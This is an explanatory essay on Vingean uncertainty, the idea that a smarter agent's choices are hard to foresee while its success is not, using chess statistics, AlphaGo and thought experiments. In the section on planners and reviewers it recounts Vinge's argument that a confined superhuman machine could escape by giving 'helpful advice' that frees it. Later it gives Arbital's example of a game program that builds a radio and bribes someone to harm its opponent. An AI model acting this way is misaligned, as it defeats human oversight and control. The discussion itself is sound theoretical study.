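# Vingean Uncertainty: Foreseeing a Smarter Agent's Success but Not Its Choices

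## Predicting a smarter agent's success without predicting its choices

Vingean uncertainty is being unsure what a more capable agent will do next, but surer of where its actions will lead. The term comes from the literature on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to, and is named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, says that when people consider a sufficiently intelligent program, they become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result.

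The standard illustrations are a drive to the airport and a game of chess, both from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city and getting a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor doesn't know the streets and can't predict which way the car will go at an intersection even as it slows down, let alone the whole sequence of turns. But the visitor can predict, before getting in, that the car will end up at the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of town, though every turn might then be different.

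Forecasts usually work forward from the present, as when an astronomer starts with the planets' current positions and steps a model through time. Some simple cases allow a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without tracing each flip. But the same shortcut also gives the face at minute 37. The passenger's method is unusual because it gives the last step but none of the steps in between, and it doesn't require knowing the starting point.

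The prediction requires some knowledge of the driver. The passenger must know that the friend wants them to make the flight, and must believe that the friend plans well enough to get there. The friend must also know enough about the city. Yudkowsky calls this last condition a very abstract relation between the driver and the city, since the passenger can rely on it without knowing a single street. All three conditions must hold. A well-meaning friend who is new to the city gets lost, and one who secretly wants the visitor to stay the weekend may drive skillfully but not to the airport.

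In the chess example, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a mere grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell these two levels of skill apart. To guess either man's next move, he could only look for the best move he himself can find, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes only his prediction of the outcome. He assigns more probability to final positions that are wins for Kasparov, and less to draws and wins for Mr. G. Kasparov's winning positions are a huge and vague class, but a great many possible games would still count against the prediction. Since both men want to win, the prediction depends on a judgment of their relative skill. If Kasparov's opponent were as strong as he is, knowing that Kasparov wants to win would help very little in predicting the result.

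The weak player can still predict something about the moves. In a companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky lists guesses that even someone who plays about two games a year could make. Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and he won't make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him on the next turn. It is less certain that he won't expose his queen, because a queen sacrifice may have a point that the weak player has missed. The weak player can therefore give only rough odds on the next move but can be almost certain of the result.

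Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a process doesn't need a mind for us to predict its outcome without predicting its steps. One gave the example of a pinball machine, where nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied by simplifying the machine to a set of tubes with junctions where the ball falls left or right at random. Anyone who knows the odds at each junction can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. An amateur can't work out in the same way that Kasparov will win from the odds they give each of his moves, because that prediction depends on knowing that he is trying to win.

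The thermostat is a harder case. If you set one to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter who raised this example thought the driver, Kasparov and the thermostat were all unmysterious in the same way, as systems that vary their actions to keep the result the same. That seems right about the result, but the actions are hard to foresee for different reasons. The thermostat's owner lacks information, and could predict every switch with a minute-by-minute record of the room's temperature. The airport passenger is partly in the same position, and might guess most of the turns with a good map. In chess, Kasparov and the amateur can both see the whole board, and the amateur still can't find the move. The chess case isolates the ignorance that comes from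 being the weaker thinker, which is the kind that troubled Vinge.

The confidence about results has a longer history. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. The filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way, whereas Romeo can change his path to reach the same end. James took this as the mark of a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar idea to predict behavior in *True Believers* (1981). His "intentional stance" treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. In one of his examples, a Mrs. Gardner learns by phone that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner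 and picking up wine on the way. A human eavesdropper at once predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who thinks only in terms of physics has to compute the car's movement through every intersection along the route. Neither example needs an agent smarter than its observer, however, since anyone watching Romeo could have thought of climbing the wall.

### Where the name comes from

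Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, is a chimpanzee with surgically enhanced, human-level intelligence. Vinge later said the "important" story would have been the sequel about the first amplified human, which he never wrote. He did once try something similar, but John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, a companion to the Arbital entry, reprints Vinge's recollection at length, including the practical moral he drew, which was that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage or write about them as children or in disguise. He added an option Campbell never mentioned, which was to write about them when they are senile. Vinge had tried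 to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way, and found that he couldn't continue once the outcome depended on a mind greater than his own.

Vinge later applied this lesson to the real future in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and argued that people would then have to discard their existing models. He wrote that science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel this problem, as "an opaque wall across the future".

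In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a 1998 collection of comments invited by the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future beyond the singularity would be unpredictable. He argued that superintelligent beings would have great power to make the world fit their values, so someone who could work out those values could say a good deal about the world that followed. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes this comment at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Vinge's own position in the 1998 discussion was milder than the image of a wall suggests. He held that progress would become less understandable than past progress had been, and that this would be a difference in kind.

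Yudkowsky argued against the stronger reading. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he co-founded, he named Vinge as the advocate of an "Event Horizon" school, placed himself in a different school, and split the Event Horizon thesis into two claims. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as smart as it is, so the future after its arrival is "absolutely unpredictable".

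Being unable to predict a smarter agent's choices doesn't mean being unable to predict anything about it. An amateur playing chess against Kasparov has little idea which moves Kasparov will make but hardly doubts that he will win. On Arbital's account, accepting Vingean uncertainty includes rejecting the claim that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

How much this lets us predict depends on whether we know the agent's goal. In chess, the rules supply it. When an agent's goals are unknown, we can predict less, but we can still infer some things. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They might have no idea what it was for, but they could still recognize its superconducting cables as an efficient way of moving power and infer that someone very capable had designed it. They would still be far from able to predict what the machine will do to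 its surroundings.

### Vinge's law, Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

Three easily confused ideas are named after Vinge. One of them, Vinge's law, is a rule about fiction. In Yudkowsky's wording, characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. *Vinge's Law* collects several ways to cheat from Yudkowsky's advice to writers. An author can plant the ingredients of a solution in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. Fast thinking is easier to fake than deep thinking because, as the novelist Larry Niven observed, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

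Vinge's principle is about prediction, and a forecaster can't use a novelist's tricks, because they rely on deciding what works in the story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, roughly because anyone who could predict the moves could also play them.

Vingean uncertainty combines the belief that a smarter agent's actions are hard to foresee with confidence in the outcome. The principle explains why the actions are hard to foresee but gives no reason for that confidence. An observer can hold the first belief without the second. For example, someone watching a chess master who may have taken a bribe to lose can't foresee the moves or the result.

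Arbital, the source of these labels, uses them inconsistently. Its list of related entries describes Vinge's law with a sentence about predicting people smarter than oneself, which is the principle. It also uses "Vingean unpredictability" to mean only ignorance of an agent's actions. A reader who sees one of these terms elsewhere should check whether the writer is claiming only that smart agents are hard to predict, or also that their success is easy to predict, which needs separate evidence.

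### Planners and reviewers

An amateur watching Kasparov play chess doesn't have to decide anything, but sometimes a person must approve or reject a smarter agent's choices before they take effect.

Suppose a town's water board asks an AI system for a plan to halve the leakage from its pipes within three years, on a fixed budget. The system is better at this work than anyone on the board. Its two-hundred-page plan specifies which pipes to dig up and in what order, which valves to keep shut, and how far to lower the pressure and on which nights. The board reads the plan and votes on whether to carry it out. Here the system is the *planner* and the board is the *reviewer*. The planner's *goal* is whatever outcome guides its choices, whether or not it has anything like a desire for that outcome.

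Unlike Kasparov's opponent, the board doesn't have to predict the choices, because they are written down. The members can read that valve 14 stays shut through March. They may not see why it should stay shut, or what follows when that instruction is combined with three hundred others. They can check that the prices add up and that the water pressure stays within legal limits. But their reason for expecting the leakage to halve will probably resemble the airport passenger's: the system is good at this, knows the network, and is trying to halve the leakage.

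People already disagreed about such arrangements when Vinge wrote in 1993. He reports a proposal by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, to surround superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought physical confinement hopeless. He compared it to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge gives no example of such advice, so his argument rests on intuition and falls well short of a demonstration. Still, it bears directly on Drexler's proposal, which depends on people examining the machines' results. In Vinge's example, the masters do examine the advice, find it helpful, perhaps correctly, and free the prisoner by acting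 on it.

Even with a correct belief about the planner's goal, the water board couldn't predict everything the plan would do. Yampolskiy remarks that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe, most with harmful side effects. He doesn't estimate the proportion, which surely depends on the task. But the board can be right that the pipes will stop leaking and still have no idea what will happen to the hospital at the end of the line on low-pressure nights. The members have the plan in front of them, but they believe it will work mainly because of what they believe about the planner. If they also predict its effects from the planner's goal, it is unclear what they could still judge by reading the plan.

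## Why the exact choices cannot be foreseen, and when they can

Vinge's principle puts the amateur's failure to foresee Kasparov's moves down to a difference in skill. Arbital argues for it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Written out, the argument has five steps:

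1. Suppose you can predict, in any position, the exact move that a stronger player would make there.
2. Then, whenever you reach a position in your own games, you can make the stronger player's move.
3. Anyone who makes the stronger player's move in every position plays as well as the stronger player.
4. You don't play as well as the stronger player.
5. So you can't predict the stronger player's exact move in every position.

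Building a chess program doesn't help people foresee its moves. Deep Blue's developers wrote its code but, as Yampolskiy notes, didn't know what it would decide at each turn.

Yampolskiy turns the same reasoning into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. By definition, nobody is that smart, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

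In chess, anyone who can predict a player's move can also make it, because knowing the move is enough to play it. This isn't true when carrying out a choice takes separate skill. A spectator might know exactly where a tennis champion will aim every serve and still be unable to hit one. To match a player's skill, someone must also be able to predict the player's moves in new situations. Someone who has memorized Kasparov's published games can predict every move in them, but won't know what to play once an opponent tries something new.

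If "smart" refers only to the quality of decisions, a person who makes the same decisions as the system is, by definition, as smart as it is. If speed counts too, a person who needed a year for each decision could match all of them and still be less smart than the system.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", so a person who foresaw 99 decisions out of 100 would still count as unable to predict them. He accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance. His proof doesn't support his final claim that unpredictability will forever rule out completely safe AI. An amateur who can't foresee any of a chess program's moves may still know that they will all be legal, because the program can't make illegal moves. Some safety properties might also be knowable without predicting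 specific actions.

### Objections to the argument

A commenter on Arbital's entry pointed out that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all of its computations on paper, and wondered whether Deep Blue was really better at chess than people, or only faster. If a program examines a million positions a second for three minutes, a person checking the same positions at one a second, without sleeping, would need more than five and a half years to learn its first move.

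Someone who did calculate the program's move on paper could then play that move too, and in a game without a clock would play exactly as well as the program. Predicting a player therefore still means being able to match that player. But a person's strength depends on the time available, so the argument has to give the predictor and the player the same time limit. The commenter came to much the same view, and accepted the principle for Deep Blue only under time constraints.

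Weaker players often guess a stronger player's individual moves correctly. This doesn't conflict with the argument, which only rules out guessing correctly in every position. How often a weaker player will be right doesn't follow from the argument, but it can be measured from chess records.

Another objection is that ability doesn't lie on one scale. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches a range of options that humans handle badly. Its strategies may still surprise people, and the entry suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Being surprised by an agent is therefore poor evidence that it is smarter than you. Conversely, the water board's system may plan the whole network better than anyone in town and still be worse than a local engineer at judging one old valve. The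 engineer might then foresee the system's choice about that valve, including its mistake.

Greater skill also doesn't make an agent able to predict weaker players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves of Leela, a neural-network chess engine, with moves that people had played. One strong version matched the human move 40% of the time, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. That makes sense if the engine is looking for good moves, since knowing the best move doesn't tell you which mistake a beginner will make. None of this weakens the argument for Vinge's principle, which needs only the premise that identical choices are equally good. But the agents have to be compared on their skill at the choices in question, and general intelligence may be a bad guide to that.

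Finally, a predictor might use a machine. Arbital limits its claim to prediction "without machine aid". It has to, because anyone with a copy of a chess program can usually find out its next move by running the copy. Chess cheats do this with a hidden phone. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, describes a statistical model that helps catch them. The model uses a player's rating to project how often the player should agree with a computer's first choice, then measures how far the real games depart from that projection. Suspecting a player who keeps finding the engine's moves rests on the same reasoning as Vinge's principle, since such a player either plays like an engine or is consulting one.

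A water board that ran its planner a second time could, like the cheat, predict the plan perfectly without understanding it any better.

These objections narrow the claim that nobody can predict a smarter mind. If one agent can't choose as well as another in some domain, given the same time and aids, then under those conditions it can't predict the other's exact choice every time. We can't infer from this how often, or where, its predictions will fail.

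### How often people match a chess engine

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, compared moves from tournament games with the first choice of Rybka 3, which had recently been the strongest chess program. They grouped the games by the players' Elo ratings, which chess federations calculate from results. A good club player is rated about 1600, a grandmaster is usually rated above 2500, and world champions have been rated around 2800. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

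The match rates below are for games played between 2006 and 2009. The last two columns show each rate multiplied by itself, assuming that every move has the same independent chance of a match.

| Players' rating | Matches with the engine's first choice | Ten matches in a row | Forty matches in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 1 in 310 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 1 in 560 | 1 in 100 billion |
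| 2200 | 48.3% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 500 trillion |

Suppose a player matches 55% of the time. Over forty moves, an ordinary game length, the player should expect 22 matches. The chance of matching all forty is 0.55^40, or about 4 in 100 billion. So a forecaster can be right about the next move more often than not and still have almost no chance of predicting the whole game.

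The players were choosing their own moves, not trying to predict Rybka's. But their match rates are a reasonable stand-in for predictions made by looking for the best move, as Yudkowsky's about Kasparov were. Someone who had studied the program's habits might predict it better.

The independence assumption is less safe. Regan and Haworth adopt it in their model while acknowledging that a real player's consecutive moves often belong to one plan, and Regan now corrects for this after the fact. An observer who recognizes the plan will predict several moves correctly together. Some games also offer less choice than others. Suppose that in one game out of a thousand the right moves are so obvious that a player matches the engine 90% of the time. The chance of forty matches in such a game is about 1.5%, and these rare games alone would raise the overall chance to about 15 in a million. The figure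 of 4 in 100 billion illustrates well how fast small errors compound, but it is probably far too low as an estimate for real chess.

A bigger problem with reading the table as a measure of Vinge's principle is that even players about as strong as Rybka often disagreed with it. Regan and Haworth estimated Rybka's strength at the setting they used to be about 2650 to 2700. The players in the top row were roughly that strong, and they still chose a different move 44% of the time. Even the best programs agree with one another on only 75–80% of first choices, according to Regan's *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023). Much of the disagreement must come from positions with several moves of nearly the same value. If five moves are about equally good, Regan and Haworth expect a player to choose each about 20% of the time.

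A missed prediction can therefore mean either that the stronger player chose a different move that was no better, which an equally strong player would have found just as hard to predict, or that the stronger player found a better move that the predictor had overlooked. Vinge's principle is about the second case, but a plain match rate counts both as misses. Regan partly separates them by also counting a match when a player chooses a move that the engine rates equal to its first choice.

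These figures are also evidence against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Under that rule, equals would never surprise each other. In the table, most of the mismatch is already present when the gap is close to zero, and a gap of 1,100 rating points adds only 13 percentage points to it.

Much stronger players would still fall well short of a perfect match. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used the model to project match rates for a player rated 3050, higher than any human. The projected rates were 57–66%, depending on the set of games, compared with 48–55% for a player rated 2500. Today's engines are rated even higher, and Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544.

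### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* says the program's 37th move in the second game had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", and calls the move pivotal to the win. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months earlier, explains in a comment on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo itself had calculated this number as the chance that a player would select the move.

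The figure is the program's estimate of how likely a human would be to play the move, based on what it had learned from expert games, not a count from ten thousand games. It is also not the chance that a spectator would have named AlphaGo's move, since a spectator who knew that the program tended to play odd moves might have allowed for that.

Even so, the number is far below chance. The players had placed 36 stones, which left about 325 of the board's 361 points empty. Someone picking an empty point at random would have been about thirty times as likely to choose move 37 as a human player was by AlphaGo's estimate. If that estimate was anywhere near right, expertise made predictions of this move worse than random guessing, because good players had learned to play elsewhere.

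Humans can also find 1-in-10,000 moves, so such odds alone don't show that a player is superhuman. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

### Closed domains and forced moves

Vinge's principle applies to rich domains, where the agents can't compute the best choice. Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain. Arbital observes that a human who knows the basic strategies can play it perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against them. The argument's fourth step fails in such a closed domain, because the predictor plays as well as the agent.

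Exact prediction can fail even here. Tic-tac-toe played correctly ends in a draw whichever of the nine squares the first player takes, so a perfect player might start anywhere. The human can't predict the opening move, but would learn nothing from seeing it.

Checkers is harder to classify. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced that it had solved the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. But nobody has memorized the solution, so the game is closed only for a person who has the team's database, and remains as rich as before without it. Whether a domain counts as rich therefore depends on the observer and the tools available to them.

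Whether an agent's exact choices can be foreseen also depends on whether it has to stay inside the domain. Arbital's deliberately silly example is a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A game is simple only if the agent is limited to moves on the board, and every computer sits in a world much more complicated than the game it plays.

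Some choices are predictable even in rich domains. In chess, Regan and colleagues call a position forcing when only one move prevents a speedy defeat or preserves an advantage. A strong engine gives that move a much higher value than the rest, and any sufficiently skilled player is likely to find it. Someone predicting a much stronger player's move can be confident in such positions, because there is no better move that the predictor could have missed.

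Regan's figures for young children probably reflect the same thing. At the 2024 World Cadet Championships, players in the under-8 sections had an average rating of 1596. When they moved within ten seconds, they played at a rating of about 2860, give or take 245, which is world-championship level. When they took five to ten minutes, they played at about 650. The children probably moved quickly when the right move was obvious, and a child and a world champion will both choose an obvious move.

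The water board's plan will contain choices of this kind. If one main is bursting every week, the board can guess that the plan includes replacing it early. But the members can infer very little from that guess about the other three hundred instructions.

### Chaos, computability and inventions

Several other well-known limits on prediction look like Vinge's principle but have different causes. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is worthless. Better instruments can extend the forecast by a few days, but they would not help the chess amateur predict a stronger player's moves, because the amateur already knows the position exactly.

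Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem as one of two results about computer programs that are closely related to his own claim. The theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show some particular non-trivial behavior, such as producing a specific output. This limit applies to every predictor that works by computation, however intelligent, and to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones. The theorem doesn't rule out predicting individual programs. For example, if a chess program must move within three minutes, a predictor can learn its move by running it for three minutes. Vinge's principle, by contrast, concerns two particular agents and stops applying once the predictor becomes the better player.

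The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is closer to the case of the person working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. It is the claim that some complex behavior can be predicted only by running the program that produces it. This can be true even of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, which has no goal or skill. No one can predict an irreducible process by a shortcut. In chess a shortcut may well exist, and a grandmaster who sees the right move at a glance has found one that the amateur can't find.

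Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behavior of some irreducible processes can be predicted. Their simplified automata reproduce that behavior without the small details. This is like the airport passenger's forecast, except that someone still has to run the simplified automaton forward from a starting state.

Karl Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge is closer to Vinge's. Popper held that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates the point with the internet. If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper considered this argument sound but not a logical proof. He also claimed to have a proof that no scientific predictor, human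 or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, applied the idea to inventions, in a passage that the Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* reproduces. He argued that nobody can predict an invention that consists in working out a radically new concept, because predicting it would require working out the concept. Similarly, anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could already play as well as Deep Blue.

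The arguments differ in what the predictor lacks. Popper's proof is about a predictor forecasting itself, so it doesn't require a smarter agent. MacIntyre's predictor lacks a concept. The chess amateur has all the concepts and could list every legal move, but can't tell which one Kasparov will choose. These two kinds of ignorance can combine, as they do under strong uncontainability, where an agent's strategy relies on facts that the observer doesn't know.

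A common reply to Popper is that people can foresee an invention in general terms. Mises Wire mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted what television would do without knowing how to make it work. The amateur similarly expects Kasparov to win without knowing his moves, but predicting television also meant predicting that somebody would succeed in building it.

### What stays predictable

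Besides his general point about values, Bostrom made some specific predictions in the 1998 discussion, which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to start colonizing space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behavior predictable. He also thought the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of "attractors", each containing as much as possible of something the most influential people at the time were likely to value.

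The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, found it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about the world after superintelligence. He suggested starting with what a superintelligence won't do, such as anything the laws of physics forbid.

Nielsen's method has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the agent's goals. Bostrom's attractors depend on the large assumption that the builders' values end up in what they build. His prediction of a colonization wave assumes less, since more matter and energy would help with many goals, but an agent that wanted only something small and local might not expand.

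How reliably we can rule out something a smarter agent might do depends on how well we know the domain. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that we know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand where they come from, so we can believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The counterargument is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, though both had the same kind of brain, and that we have no special reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

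That worry seems fairly weak for chemistry. It is much stronger for human psychology, which Yampolskiy's source describes as complicated, full of unknown pathways, and already exploited in many surprising ways. By the same reasoning, the water board can be more confident about what its plan cannot make water do than about how the townspeople might respond to the plan.

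## Why forecasts of single moves do not add up to a forecast of the outcome

An amateur facing Deep Blue can give odds for its next move, such as perhaps 40% for the natural capture, 10% for a quiet pawn move, and almost nothing for giving away the queen. Although a game of chess is a series of moves, combining such odds for every move would not produce the amateur's forecast of the result. If Deep Blue chose its moves at those odds, it would be a much weaker player than the one the amateur expects to lose to.

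### RandomBlue

Arbital makes the point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which works like this:

1. In the current position, you give a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make.
2. A computer picks one of the moves at random, using your probabilities. If you gave a move 10%, the computer picks it one time in ten.
3. RandomBlue plays that move, you reply, and the procedure starts again.

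In any position, you make the same forecast for RandomBlue's next move as for Deep Blue's. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue will eventually lose a piece through a bad move.

Yudkowsky described an earlier version in *Expected Creative Surprises*, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. He called it RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov", and thought that it would play far worse than he does and that he could beat it easily. RYK makes the move Yudkowsky thinks is best only as often as he expects Kasparov to make it, while Yudkowsky himself would make it every time.

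Calibrating the forecasts wouldn't solve the problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Arbital points out that when Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, anyone can be well calibrated by giving each move a 5% chance, since Deep Blue will play exactly one of them. A RandomBlue that picked its moves using those odds would play random legal moves.

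Kasparov occasionally makes moves that look dreadful to an amateur, so an amateur forecasting his play is right to give them some probability. Kasparov makes these moves when they work, while RYK makes them just as often but regardless of whether they work. Yudkowsky worded this loosely when he wrote that RYK would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make. One reader thought this was a contradiction, because a good forecaster should give no probability to moves Kasparov would never make, and then RYK wouldn't make them either.

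### An example with two moves

Suppose a player must choose between two moves, x and z. An amateur watching the game thinks x would win 60% of the time. Move z looks bad to the amateur, who gives it a 5% chance of being brilliant. The amateur thinks z would win 90% of the time if it is brilliant and 27% of the time if it isn't. That averages to about 30% (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 27%), so the amateur would play x.

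An expert can tell when z is brilliant and plays it only then, which is 5% of the time. RandomBlue, which can't detect this, also plays z 5% of the time, but at random.

| The amateur's forecast | Expert | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing z | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of winning, before the move | 61.5% | 58.5% |
| Chance of winning, after seeing x | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning, after seeing z | 90% | 30% |

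The amateur, who would always play x, would win 60% of the time. That is less often than the expert but more often than RandomBlue, just as Yudkowsky expected to play better than RYK.

A difference of three percentage points matters because a game has many moves. If a player faced a choice like this on each of forty turns, both the expert and RandomBlue would play the unlikely move about twice in an average game. All of the expert's unlikely moves would be brilliant, while nearly all of RandomBlue's would be mistakes. RandomBlue would avoid the unlikely move for a whole game only about 13% of the time.

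The amateur also learns about the move the expert rejects. If the expert plays x, then z can't have been brilliant, and the amateur's estimate for z falls from 30% to 27%, but it stays at 30% if RandomBlue plays x.

### When a surprising move is good news

A surprising move suggests that a competent player will do better than you expected, while the same surprise from a random player suggests it will do worse. Arbital gives a general argument for the competent case. If you are playing against Deep Blue and it plays z when you expected x, it must have rated z above every other move. You might have overrated x, but it is easier to believe that you underrated z than that you overrated thirty other moves. So you should usually conclude that z is stronger than it looked and that your position is worse than you thought.

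There are exceptions, because one hidden fact can spoil many moves at once. Suppose you have a threat that you haven't noticed, and it defeats every natural reply. Deep Blue may then give up its queen because every other move loses faster. The surprising move is Deep Blue's best option, but it should make you more hopeful.

Chess players recognize moves that are better than they look. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 820 moves that users of the website Lichess had marked as brilliant and evaluated them with two chess programs, Leela and Maia. Maia imitates human players and here played at a rating of about 1900. When the programs examined only ten positions, both tended to give the brilliant moves a low chance of winning. The estimates rose as the programs examined more positions, but Maia's stayed well below Leela's. *Generating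 Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses the gap between a shallow and a deep evaluation of the best move as part of a score for how counter-intuitive a position is.

This is weak evidence about surprising moves in general, since people rarely call a move brilliant if it loses. A better test would collect every move that a weak forecaster thought unlikely, including the bad ones, and compare how strong and weak players did after making them.

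The observer also has to know what kind of player made the move. In the example above, you can't tell this from a single move, because the expert and RandomBlue both play z 5% of the time. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be facing either one. After seeing z you still think so, and your forecast is 60%, halfway between 90% and 30%. That is the same as after x, so you have learned almost nothing about the result from the surprising move.

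A real broken program probably wouldn't match your odds so closely. Suppose it picks x or z by tossing a coin. It then plays z ten times as often as a working program would, so seeing z is evidence that the program is broken. If you initially thought it equally likely to be working or broken, your forecast after z falls to about 36%. For z to be good news, you would have to be about 91% sure beforehand that the program was working.

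The water board can apply the same reasoning to the instruction to keep valve 14 shut through March. If the members are nearly certain that the system is working properly, a strange instruction may mean that it has found something they missed. If they are only moderately confident, they should treat the instruction as a warning. This assumes that the system is trying to reduce leakage, and a surprising instruction means something different if its goals are in doubt.

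### Real programs that play from forecasts

The chess program Allie, described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), is close to a real RandomBlue. It is a neural network trained on 91 million online games to predict the next move of a human player with a given rating. The simplest version predicted the moves of a player as strong as its opponent, then picked its own move at random according to the predicted probabilities. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 fast games against people on Lichess.

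The simplest version performed at 1134 against opponents rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. It scored 11.1% against players rated above 2400.

The RandomBlue example suggests why. A beginner's unlikely moves are often plain mistakes, so Allie loses little by making similar moves at random. An expert's unlikely moves more often have a reason behind them, and drawing moves at random doesn't reproduce that reasoning.

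A version that always played the move it thought most likely for a 2500-rated player did better, performing at 2260 against opponents of that strength. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that a forecaster who plays their best guess will beat one who picks moves at random from their own forecasts. When Allie also searched through possible continuations, its performance rose to 2528. But the search barely changed how often Allie's first choice matched the human's move, raising it from 55.7% to 55.9%. These percentages are averages over players of all levels, and the search did improve predictions for the strongest players. Even so, two programs can be almost equally good at predicting single moves and differ by hundreds of rating points over whole games.

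*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about programs that learn from several experts. If a program averages the experts' probabilities for each move and picks a move at random according to those averages, the expected quality of its moves equals the average of the experts' quality, so it can't be better than the best expert. A program that always picks the most probable move can be better than the best expert, because the experts' individual mistakes tend to get outvoted. One of the paper's networks, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, reached a rating of about 1500 when it almost always chose its most probable move.

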